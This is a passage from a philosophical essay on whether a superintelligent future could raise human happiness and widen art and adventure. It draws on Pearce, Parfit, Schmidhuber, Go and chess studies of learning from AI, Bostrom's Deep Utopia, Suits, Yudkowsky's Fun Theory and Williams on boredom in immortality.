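David Pearce, a British philosopher, proposed in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's usual mood far above today's. Under his proposal, people would still have better and worse moods and respond to what happened to them, but the worst mood would be better than the best one today.

Suppose moods that now run from −10 to +10 were all raised by 25, so that they ran from +15 to +35. A person at +30 who put a hand on a hot stove and dropped to +16 would still have a reason to pull it away, but a person fixed at +35 would feel just as wonderful with the hand on the stove. The same goes for a quarrel with a friend or a mistake at work, since someone whose mood never changes gets no signal from it that something needs attention. In Bostrom's letter, the writer similarly says that all emotions have a function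 and warns that "fools will build fools' paradises".

Picard's favoured explanation of ecstatic seizures shows how this could go wrong. According to a popular theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the body and registers an error when the actual signals differ. Picard suspects that the seizure interrupts those error signals in the insula, and that the patient feels bliss because they have no uncertainty for a few seconds. If she is right, someone who made the state permanent would feel that everything was fine because they could no longer notice when it wasn't. Her account is still a hypothesis, and she offers a rival one in which the insula handles surprise more generally. Other kinds of joy may also work differently.

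Pearce's raised range might not work either. People might notice a drop from one wonderful mood to a slightly less wonderful one and still ignore it. Some people who are cheerful nearly all the time still avoid danger, which is some evidence that the range could work, but they have bad days too. The proposal also assumes that moods have a real zero, so that adding 25 to all of them makes life better. If only the differences between moods matter, a person at +30 would be no better off than someone at +5 is today. Most people's experience counts against that view, because a long depression is bad even for someone who can no longer remember anything else.

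### Are some goods in a different class?

The argument so far relies on only one good, feeling well. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if all or almost all people who know both would choose it over any quantity of the other. He thought that people who had used their intellect and imagination would not give up a life that uses them for any amount of an animal's pleasures, even if that life left them less contented.

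Mill's test is a reasonable way to judge between human lives, and people with ecstatic epilepsy are well placed to compare two states that most of us can't. But the judges must be free of compulsion, because otherwise heroin would rank highly. Nobody can yet judge posthuman lives this way, and people who became posthuman might be no more impartial about posthuman life than the adult in Bostrom's comparison is about romantic love.

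The philosopher Derek Parfit extended the idea beyond pleasure. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he compares a hundred years of life at its very best with an eternity of Muzak and potatoes. Each day of the drab life is worth living, but he thinks no number of those days could be as good for him as the century. On this view, the best things in life are worth more than any amount of lesser ones.

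Saying that the best things strictly outrank lesser ones is different from saying that they are worth a great deal more. Suppose an hour of Mozart is worth a million hours of Muzak. Two hundred years of Muzak, about 1.75 million hours, are then worth more than the hour of Mozart. If Mozart strictly outranks Muzak, no amount of Muzak is worth more than that hour. The two views also have different implications for risk. At a rate of a million to one, a one-in-a-billion chance of the hour of Mozart is worth only a thousandth of an hour of Muzak, so it isn't worth giving up a whole hour for. Someone who applies the strict ranking to chances as well should give up the hour, or even a thousand years of Muzak, for that chance.

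Parfit's verdict can also be reached in a milder way. Suppose the first hour of Muzak is worth 1 and each later hour is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before. The total then stays below 1,000 however long the Muzak plays, so no amount of it can match an hour of Mozart worth 2,000. But because the value of that hour is finite, we don't have to give up Muzak for a tiny chance of Mozart.

| Choice | Million-to-one rate | Strict ranking | Muzak capped at 1,000 |
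|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of Mozart, or 200 years of Muzak | Muzak | Mozart | Mozart |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of an hour of Mozart, or a certain hour of Muzak | Muzak | Mozart | Muzak |

Parfit saw a problem with the strict version. Music can be ranked in small steps from Mozart to Haydn, who is nearly as good, and on down to Muzak. At each step, it seems that enough of the slightly worse music would make up for losing the better. If that is always true, enough Muzak would make up for losing Mozart. Anyone who thinks posthuman goods would outrank all human ones faces the same problem, especially if people could get from one to the other by small steps, as in Bostrom's letter. It would be hard to say which step took them into a different class.

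### The case for a ceiling

The value of Muzak is capped, and the value of every other good may be too. Freedom from pain and good health clearly have limits, since a person with no pain can't have less and a person in perfect health can't get healthier. Much of what people would ask for first is like this, so a person could get most of the available benefit from these goods quite early.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss several reasons to expect limits on feeling too. Neurons need a short rest after firing, which limits how fast they can fire. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy correctly reply that this doesn't tell us where the limit on experience is. Another argument, from the philosopher Michael Plant, is that processing sensations uses energy, so evolution would have had little reason to make feelings stronger than they needed to be to get an animal to act. That is a good reason to doubt that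 the brains people have now could feel pleasures millions of times better than eating lunch. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that redesigned brains could, because if natural selection kept feelings weak to save energy, someone with energy to spare could make them stronger.

People also get used to things. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that adaptation happens over time and so doesn't limit how intense a single moment can be. This is true, but a peak that wears off within a week adds little to a whole life. Adaptation is the main obstacle to making the best hours last, and Pearce's proposal is largely an attempt to get round it by changing the level of happiness people return to.

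The objection from diminishing returns is harder to answer. People hear loudness roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a sound's intensity. Suppose pleasure works the same way, and each tenfold increase in the relevant brain activity adds one point to how good an experience feels. If the best human moments score 10, a mind with a million times the activity would score only 16, or 60 percent more, and the next point would take ten times as much activity again. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that an increase in pain too small for anyone to notice might still make the experience worse. This is hard to reconcile with a thought experiment in the same paper, which measures the range of experience by counting the steps that a person does notice.

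A curve like this applies to getting more of one kind of experience, but the hope also includes new kinds. In Bostrom's letter, the writer asks what people would be missing if they had no ear for music, and then what else they might be missing now. A deaf person who gained hearing would have a new kind of experience, not a slightly stronger version of touch. If there are many senses, emotions or forms of understanding that human brains can't support, each could bring large early gains, and a life could keep improving long after any one pleasure had levelled off. Nobody knows how many there are, or whether a creature with human concerns would care about most of them.

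## How could a superintelligence widen art and adventure?

Soares gives art and adventure as examples of things a friendly superintelligence could help people improve, but he doesn't say how. For art, a plausible answer starts with the limits on what human audiences can see, hear and remember, and on how long they live.

Composers use sounds between roughly 20 and 20,000 vibrations a second because human ears pick up little else. Painters mix colours for eyes with three kinds of colour receptor, though many birds have four. Around 1570 Thomas Tallis wrote *Spem in alium*, a choral piece for forty separate voices, and most listeners hear the voices blend together because nobody can follow forty melodies at once. A church in Halberstadt, Germany, has been playing an organ piece by John Cage since 2001, so slowly that it should end in 2640 and no listener will live long enough to hear it all.

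Limits can also help artists. Sonnets have only fourteen lines, and few readers wish they were longer. But poets chose that limit, unlike the limit on how many melodies a person can follow at once.

### Four routes to new art

The most direct way past these limits is to widen the audience's capacities. If listeners could follow all forty voices in Tallis's motet, the existing piece would become richer for them, and composers could write new music for such listeners. Musical training already does this on a small scale, since trained listeners may notice a theme returning upside down, which untrained listeners usually miss. Nobody knows whether following the fortieth voice would add nearly as much as following the fourth.

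People need to change less to enjoy new media. Nobody needed a different brain to enjoy the first films in the 1890s, and a farmer from 1400 could probably have learned to follow one in an evening. A superintelligence might invent media that human engineers would take centuries to develop, such as a recording of how it felt to be someone else on a particular afternoon. Judging by film and video games, the gain would be real but modest.

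Soares also hopes that humanity will have new kinds of mind as friends, with their own wants and joys. These minds could make and enjoy art. How much people got from that art would depend on how much they had in common with the artists. A dog can hear sonatas for years and get nothing from them. But an artist who shared half our senses and concerns might describe from the inside a life that the reader will never live, as good novelists already do. Art that only the new minds could enjoy might still make the future better, but it wouldn't improve any human life.

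A superintelligence could also search through works that are already possible. Ignoring rhythm, there are 12^50, or about 10^54, melodies of 50 notes drawn from one octave. If eight billion people each listened to a new one every ten seconds for a century, they would hear only about 2.5 × 10^18 of them. Almost all the melodies they missed would be dull, so besides speed, a superintelligence would need a good way to tell which ones are worth hearing.

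### Interest as progress in compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) presents a formal theory of what makes things interesting. It argues that people find something interesting for as long as they are learning to describe it more briefly. In a round such as "Row, Row, Row Your Boat", a listener may at first hear several tangled melodies. Once they notice that every voice sings the same tune a few beats apart, they can compress the music by remembering only the tune and the delay.

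Let h be everything an observer has seen and heard so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a method of compression, p, needs to describe it. When the observer learns something, an old method gives way to a new one, and the reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old method, h) − C(new method, h)

Both methods have to describe the same data. Otherwise a history that had simply grown longer would look like a failure to learn. With invented numbers for single pieces of music, the formula works like this:

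| What the listener hears | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new piece with a pattern they can find | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| Pure noise | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| A tune they know by heart | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Schmidhuber equates beauty with having a short description, so the familiar tune may still be beautiful. But it is no longer interesting, because he defines interest as the rate at which something is becoming simpler to the observer.

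The theory explains why neither a dark room nor a screen of white noise holds anyone's attention for long. The noise carries far more information by the usual measure, but there is nothing in it to learn. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious programs whenever their predictions failed. Such a program can get stuck on noise, which it will never predict, so from 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. The theory also allows for differences in taste. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and says that people who have studied its rules tend to appreciate it more.

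If the theory is right, no single work can stay interesting forever. Suppose a listener first needs 900 bits to describe the new piece in the table, and the shortest possible description is 300 bits. The listener can then earn at most 600 bits of reward from the piece, however long they live. A better mind won't necessarily get more out of it. A listener with a larger memory might earn all 600 bits by finding a pattern that other people miss, but a mind that already knew every such pattern would need only 300 bits at the first hearing, so it would earn no reward and find the piece dull. With a good enough model of each listener, a superintelligence could find works just beyond what that person can already grasp.

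The theory leaves out much of what people want from art. Schmidhuber considers only the reward that comes from learning, and sets aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. But people play the same record for forty years, long after they have learned every note. The formula also gives the same reward to a crossword and an elegy that save the same number of bits, because it has no term for what one person is trying to tell another or for whether a war novel portrays war truthfully.

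The evidence was thin as well. Schmidhuber cited work by Baldi and Itti in which a related measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. He only proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when they are learning fastest.

A superintelligence that searched for art using this formula alone would probably find some excellent puzzles. It could also score well by changing the listener instead of the music, which raises the question of when a guide is widening someone's taste and when it is rewriting it.

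The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which are combining familiar ideas, exploring what is possible within a set of rules, and changing the rules so that new things become possible. Schmidhuber's account fits combination well, since he describes artists putting familiar things together so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the separate parts. But because his formula only counts bits, it can't distinguish writing a clever new fugue, which explores existing rules, from inventing the fugue, which changed them. Searching through 50-note melodies is exploration, however powerful the searcher. Wider capacities, new media and new minds would change the rules, so they seem more likely to lead to art that nobody today can picture.

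### The parts of an adventure

An adventure usually involves the unknown, risk, effort, companions, and a lasting change in the person who goes. A superintelligence could probably enlarge some of these much more than others.

Our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars to explore, and people who lived for thousands of years could visit a few of them. A superintelligence could also build worlds for people to explore. But it could easily spoil the exploration, because people would have less to discover if it had already mapped every place they went. In Yudkowsky's invented world, people keep science secret so that others can discover it, and a superintelligence might likewise have to keep what it knows from the people it guides.

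Of all the parts of adventure, a friendly superintelligence would be most likely to reduce the risk. A polar explorer in 1911 could easily lose his toes or die. If doctors could restore anyone from a backup, a climber who died in a fall could try again the following week. Some climbers would say that this was no longer climbing, though most already use ropes to make it safer. People could still lose ten years' work or a friend's respect, and that may be enough to make something an adventure. Most adventures people have now, like moving abroad or starting a company, are unlikely to kill them.

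People could put in more effort as their abilities grew. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he had an idiotic grin whenever he made progress. On his theory, a task that is far too hard is as dull as one far too easy, so people with greater abilities would need harder tasks. They could also take on longer ones, such as a project that took one person four hundred years. It is an open question whether the effort would still matter when a machine could do the job in a second.

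Travelling companions could become more varied. Part of the fun of travelling with someone is that they notice things you don't, and a friend who could sense magnetic fields would notice more of them. Two people who travelled together for two centuries might also form a kind of friendship that present lives are too short for.

A superintelligence might widen adventure most by letting it change people more. Adventurers today come back with memories, some new skills and perhaps a different view of home. Someone who gained a new sense along the way would come back with much more, including experiences they couldn't explain to anyone who had stayed behind. But like Bostrom's adult who has discovered romantic love, they wouldn't be an impartial judge of the change.

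### What players have learned from machines

All of this is speculation about minds and machines that don't exist yet. But machines have been far better than any human at Go and chess for years, and researchers have measured what people have learned from them.

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished observers. Brinkmann and colleagues report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a stronger version. Gobet and Sala quote him in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If Ke was right, people still had a poor idea of how good play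 could be after studying Go for thousands of years. Soares believes people have a similarly poor idea of how good life in general could be.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of their games from 1950 to 2021. For each move, a superhuman program, KataGo, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. The move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the player had a 55 percent chance of winning after KataGo's move and a 52 percent chance after their own, their move scored 97. Scores changed fairly little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs.

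Players also began trying new moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. After 2016, that move started to come earlier than the previous trend would suggest. Before the superhuman programs, these new moves were clearly worse on average, scoring about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.6 points.

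The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although almost every game had left all recorded sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the new moves and whether the new moves caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes at least the programs' influence on quality more credible. Players in the Korean Army, who couldn't use the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players who could use it did.

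In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in the patterns of activity inside its network, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

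Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2700, close to the top of the world rankings. They first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
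| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are less impressive than they look because each player tried only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one. The study had no comparison group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

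The grandmasters' comments are more relevant to art than their scores. They called some of the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one of them described a plan as "not natural". In one line of play, White gives up the queen, the most valuable piece, and then continues developing the others. People who had spent much of their lives on chess found new things to admire in it because a machine had played them. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of knowledge that only machines have. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people can acquire some of this knowledge.

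The grandmasters didn't learn everything. One concept involved playing for space with fewer pieces than the opponent. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards. The researchers had also filtered out the concepts that another AI couldn't learn from examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn at all.

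### Will everyone end up making the same thing?

People who learn from the same machine may become more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers got story ideas from a language model, readers rated their stories more highly, but the stories were also more alike.

Go has a much longer record. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. There are roughly 16,000 ways to play the first two moves, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Players used only 256 of them, and eight account for 90 percent of the games. Variety rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Some rare openings came back, but no new family of openings appeared. Human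 players had innovated far more in the early 1930s, when Go Seigen, Kitani Minoru and other young professionals took up radically new openings before anyone knew how well they worked.

Beheim and Shin and colleagues can both be right if players have mostly found new moves inside old openings. In Boden's terms, the programs would then have helped people explore Go without transforming how they play it. Brinkmann and colleagues report that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017. Some of this convergence comes from players getting better at winning. Art has no equivalent of winning, so the same convergence there would be a greater loss.

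Other things besides AI also make people more alike. The variety of Go openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. Beheim notes that the decline came as a few large groups of players replaced many small ones. If everyone took advice from one superintelligence, they would form a single group larger than any of these. The superintelligence could give each person different advice, but someone would have to make variety one of its aims.

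Board games are also easier to learn from than art would be. A player who doubts a strange move can play it out and see who wins. If a superintelligence recommended a strange symphony, people could only listen a few times and see whether they came to like it. Some would give up too early, and others would talk themselves into liking it because a superintelligence had recommended it.

Even in Go, people have absorbed only a little of what the machines can do. *Computers and chess masters* cites a study in which the quality of players' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Beheim reports that no human has ever passed 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. With a gap that size, the human would win about one game in 1,600. People could learn better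 moves from the programs without gaining the capacity to find such moves throughout a whole game.

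## Would challenge, purpose and novelty last?

Most professional Go players carried on after programs overtook them in 2016, but Lee Sedol retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent nobody could beat. A friendly superintelligence would put everyone in his position in every activity. One objection to such a future is that human effort would be pointless. A separate objection is that people who lived long enough would run out of things worth doing. Either objection could be right without the other. People might always have new things to do, but machines would do them better, or people might do vital work for centuries and become bored with it.

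### When nobody needs your help

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the same title that this goes well beyond the end of paid work. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". People without jobs can still get fit or learn Italian, and he thinks they would do well in a culture that taught them to enjoy the arts, nature, games and conversation. Under "deep redundancy" they also lose the practical reasons for those activities. Nanobots could condition their muscles while they slept, and an AI could edit Italian directly into their brains. *David Udell's Shortform* concludes that studying from books in order to learn would then be "just masochism".

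Bostrom has five answers, which he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent. The simplest is pleasure. A technologically mature civilisation could safely keep people in bliss, so nobody would have to feel useless. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a limit on how badly things could go. But pleasure doesn't answer the objection that people may be useless, even if they feel wonderful.

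His next answer is the texture of experience, meaning what people are aware of as well as how pleasant it is. Someone with sharper perception could spend a morning on a poem or a proof and take in far more of it than anyone can now. It wouldn't matter much if a machine had written the poem or proof, since people who love *Hamlet* rarely mind that they didn't write it.

People also do some things for their own sake. A machine that walked the dog more efficiently wouldn't help an owner who likes the walk. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines a British aristocrat who drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker and reads Jane Austen by the fire. His life isn't fascinating, but he is probably happy, and nobody accuses him of cheating by living this way.

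People who want something to strive for can give themselves an artificial purpose, a goal they adopt for the sake of the effort it requires. Climbers already do this with Everest. The reviewer points out that they could hire a helicopter instead, but everyone agrees that this wouldn't count as climbing the mountain.

The last answer, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, is that for some tasks it matters who does them. A superintelligence could knit a better scarf than you can, but if your friend wants one knitted by you, only you can make it. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur. If a grandmother hoped her grandchildren would remember her, only they can fulfil that hope. This is the best of the five answers because it denies that machines can do everything better. The number of such tasks would depend on what other people want, though, and people who could redesign their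 own wants might stop wanting these things.

In one version of this answer, a person pledges to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest, so that the climb would benefit somebody. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and prefers the example of a sporting contest that a whole community cares about.

None of this would satisfy someone who thinks a meaningful life has to make the world better. Hammerton says that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds roughly this view, on which people in a post-instrumental world would lack something essential. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, and offers a theory of meaning on which it can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure. This is a fair complaint, because without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether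 the pleasure makes up for the loss.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer points out that most people today don't revolutionise society or pursue a social mission either. But a bus driver still gets people to work, even if somebody else could do the same job. In Bostrom's utopia, the buses would run better without a human driver, so the driver's work would no longer be needed.

### Life as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits considered a similar world in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. According to Suits, people play a game when four things are true:

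1. They try to bring about some state of affairs.
2. They use only the means that the rules allow.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
4. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

The efficient way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there and drop it in, but golfers use clubs because the game couldn't exist without that restriction. Suits's shorter definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

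Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every good and people already have all the knowledge they could want. One inhabitant takes up carpentry and another science. Since they could get houses and answers on request, both have chosen a less efficient method for the sake of using it, and are therefore playing games. Suits argues that playing games would be all that was left to do. He seems to overstate this, because drinking tea with a friend involves no unnecessary obstacle. He also had a doubt about his utopia. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who can't bear to think that they are only playing, so they persuade themselves that the world needs their houses and discoveries.

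Yudkowsky's post *High Challenge*, part of the Fun Theory series, argues that people need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve. He imagines a programmer who makes a game easier so that players can collect gold faster. The programmer has mistaken what players want, because if they wanted only gold, the best possible game would be a screen that displayed "YOU WIN" forever.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals like curing cancer. If you had spent twenty years looking for a cure and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, he says you should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have in solving the problem. The exception covers much of what now gives people a purpose, including the work of nurses, farmers and firefighters. Once machines had met those needs, people would be left with goals that nobody urgently needed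 them to reach, which comes close to Suits's utopia.

But Yudkowsky wants more than games. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he criticises the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. People there live for about four hundred years alongside Minds, superintelligent machines that run the ships and cities. They play complicated games, but the results have no lasting effect on their lives. If they want something, they ask a Mind. They take pride in helping less advanced civilisations, although the Minds could do that better and faster. Yudkowsky thinks people need to make their own destiny, and that "cute little roles" invented to supply meaning aren't enough.

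He proposes keeping superintelligences off the "playing field" where people make their lives, or changing people's emotions so that they don't mind the competition. He would also like people to grow into Minds themselves. These proposals reflect an ideal he calls living by your own strength, which *Free to Optimize* explains as steering your own future, even if imperfectly, towards what you prefer. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, contrasts hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, with imagined utopians who press ever better buttons that they understand less and less.

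Bostrom looks for purposes that people could have even if a machine were always ready to take over, while Yudkowsky wants the machine to hold back so that what happens in people's lives depends on what they do.

### Can chosen difficulty replace real stakes?

Yudkowsky argues that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it, even to people who refuse to take the easy way. That is a reason to remove some shortcuts. Alicorn, another LessWrong writer, replied that she would know somebody had removed them. She would resent an AI that could get her out of a difficulty and wouldn't, as she used to resent busywork at school. She plans to try making butter some day, but she is glad she doesn't have to make it whenever she wants scrambled eggs.

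If both are right, people will find their efforts hollow when there is a shortcut and resent the effort when somebody has removed the shortcut. Alicorn's butter suggests a way out: letting people choose their own difficulties in advance. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia's protections don't apply, so a climber who fell into a crevasse there could die. The reviewer in *Book Review* likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she regrets her choice. If someone rescues her, the danger was never quite real. If nobody does, a society that could easily save her is letting her die because of a decision she has taken back. Smaller stakes avoid this problem. A novelist whose book everyone hates has really failed, but nobody has to decide whether to save her life.

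The reviewer also suggests that someone could live as Napoleon for a century in a simulation, with little or no memory of utopia, and wake up afterwards. The stakes would feel entirely real. But this has the same weakness as the answer from pleasure, because it changes how the effort feels but not the outside world. It is also rather like the self-deception in the Grasshopper's vision.

Complete knowledge might spoil sport as well. The reviewer imagines a computer that can predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they will be able to lift. Only a few people with the best genes would have any chance of winning, and the one who missed a training session for a funeral would lose. Knowing the result in advance would be bad for spectators and probably for champions. It would matter less to amateurs, who already run marathons knowing roughly when they will finish and that they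 have no chance of winning.

People already get a great deal from difficulties they choose. Games, for example, can give players absorption, skill and pride. A game designer who commented on Yudkowsky's post *Complex Novelty* said that the fun in games comes from learning new skills, and that most games involve no actual threat to the player. But most players also have jobs to do or children to feed, so their enjoyment is poor evidence about a life made up only of chosen challenges. Retired people come closer to that life, and many of them thrive, but usually after decades of doing work that somebody needed.

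Different people would also lose different things. In his review *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom's book is about people much like Bostrom, an academic in a rich Western society. He notes that the book says little about honour, conquest or having a vast number of descendants. Someone who lived for conquest would find a game like golf a poor replacement.

### Would a long life use everything up?

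In "The Makropulos Case", Bernard Williams (1973) gave the best-known argument that anyone who lived long enough would become bored and indifferent. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

Bernard Williams set two conditions for an endless life worth wanting. The person living it must clearly be the same person who wants it now, and it must suit the aims that person has now. If the character of Elina Makropulos, his example, stays the same, everything that could happen to a woman with that character and make sense to her will eventually have happened. If her character changes so much that new things absorb her, she may not be bored, but it is unclear why she should look forward to that life now. Its satisfactions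 depend on aims she doesn't have, and the person enjoying them may no longer really be her.

John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that someone whose character stays fixed needn't get bored, because many pleasures are repeatable. Some aren't. If you climb a mountain only to prove that you can, you have no reason to do it again. But people return to good food, sex, music and prayer all their lives and don't tire of them if they leave enough time in between. *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's similar suggestion that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you had a century earlier.

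Fischer's reply answers Williams well, at least for lives of a few thousand years. It helps Soares less, because he hopes for far better kinds of art and adventure, not just more of the pleasures people already have. A million years of a familiar pleasure such as good tea would still be well worth having.

Bostrom's odd number seems to be a joke about Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character named Peer lives as software and has carved 162,329 table legs. Before that, he did original work in group theory, a branch of mathematics, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. A program he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals and makes him find it fascinating. Peer is perfectly happy, so he has escaped Elina's boredom, but Yudkowsky still finds the passage horrifying. He doesn't object to carving one table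 leg if it teaches something. But the last one taught Peer nothing that he hadn't learned from the others, and a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that novelty counts when it teaches something, and that some lessons are deeper than others. People who solve their first Rubik's Cube may discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scramble is still hard but teaches nothing as surprising, and a larger cube, though new, probably teaches nothing as basic.

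This explains well what is wrong with Peer's life, but it can't cover everything worth doing, because the cup of tea also fails the test. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table.

### Counting works and counting ideas

There are about 10^54 possible 50-note melodies on 12 pitches, and 12^100, or about 8 × 10^107, possible 100-note melodies. This count of possible works doesn't settle whether music could run out by Yudkowsky's test, which is about ideas.

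Suppose that every good melody combines five ideas from a stock of 1,000. One idea might be to repeat a phrase slightly higher, and another to hold back the note that listeners expect. There are about 8 trillion possible combinations, but a listener would hear every idea in just 200 melodies if no two of them shared an idea.

| What the listener wants to hear | Melodies | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
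| Every possible melody | 8 × 10^107 | 2 × 10^104 years |
| One melody for each choice of five ideas | 8 × 10^12 | about 2 billion years |
| Every idea at least once | 200 | 20 days |

The true supply of interesting music lies between the extremes. A musical idea can still interest someone who has heard it before, because combining it with another idea may produce something unexpected. But the two-billionth year of listening would surely be less exciting than the first. On Schmidhuber's compression theory, a listener who knew all the ideas would have much less left to gain.

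Yudkowsky suggests a similar count for the whole of human life. He asks readers to imagine collecting everything people have ever learned and every original story, game and friendship, then keeping only one of any that teach the same lesson. He doubts that what remained would fit into a single human brain. This is plausible, since nobody could master even today's mathematics. It suggests that people with present-day brains would run out of memory before they ran out of new ideas, and would have to forget things or increase their mental capacity.

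### Minds that grow

People who become smarter learn faster and get bored sooner, but Yudkowsky replies that they can also enjoy problems that used to be impossible for them. He would bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve a Rubik's Cube, but people can, and those who have solved one may find it easier to invent group theory. Like Schmidhuber, he thinks fun lies between the too easy and the too hard, and both limits move as a mind learns or grows.

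Yudkowsky calls the supply of problems a mind can enjoy its Fun Space. If N measures the size of the mind, the number of problems it can represent grows like 2^N. He argues that even if Fun Space grew only like N², there would be more fun than anyone could handle. Whether that is true depends on how quickly a growing mind uses up its fun, which he doesn't calculate.

Suppose a mind can find 10,000 worthwhile ideas at its present size and learns 100 of them a year. If the number it can find grows with the square of its size (an N² rule), doubling its size raises the total to 40,000, of which 30,000 are new. Suppose it learns all the new ones before it doubles again.

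| Each doubling multiplies learning speed by | Years of new ideas after 1st doubling | After 2nd | After 3rd | Total, however many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 600 | No limit |
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 75 | No limit |
| 8 | 37.5 | 18.75 | about 9.4 | 75 |

In the last row, the mind learns so quickly that endless growth gives it only 75 more years of new ideas. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and no mind could really double forever. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the worst case by having people grow slowly enough to absorb what they have learned. He expects them to leave each level after exploring only a tiny part of it, and thinks some would find this sad. Their characters would also have to change, a course that Williams distrusted.

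Yudkowsky also gives a mathematical reason to think that deep ideas may never run out. The Nth Busy Beaver number is the longest run of any very simple computer program with N internal states that starts with no input and eventually stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. No single procedure can work out all of them, so finding more will keep requiring new ideas. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive, and admits that people might not want to spend eternity on it. One commenter found the thought of proving useless theorems forever more horrifying than endless artificial pleasure.

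*thinking (ever better) will continue*, an online note, claims more broadly that minds will probably always have major problems to solve, because there is no end to learning how to think better. Its author guesses that the end of thought is more than ten billion years away at the 2024 rate of thinking. Mathematicians show no sign of running out of problems, but they could have plenty left after solving the most important ones.

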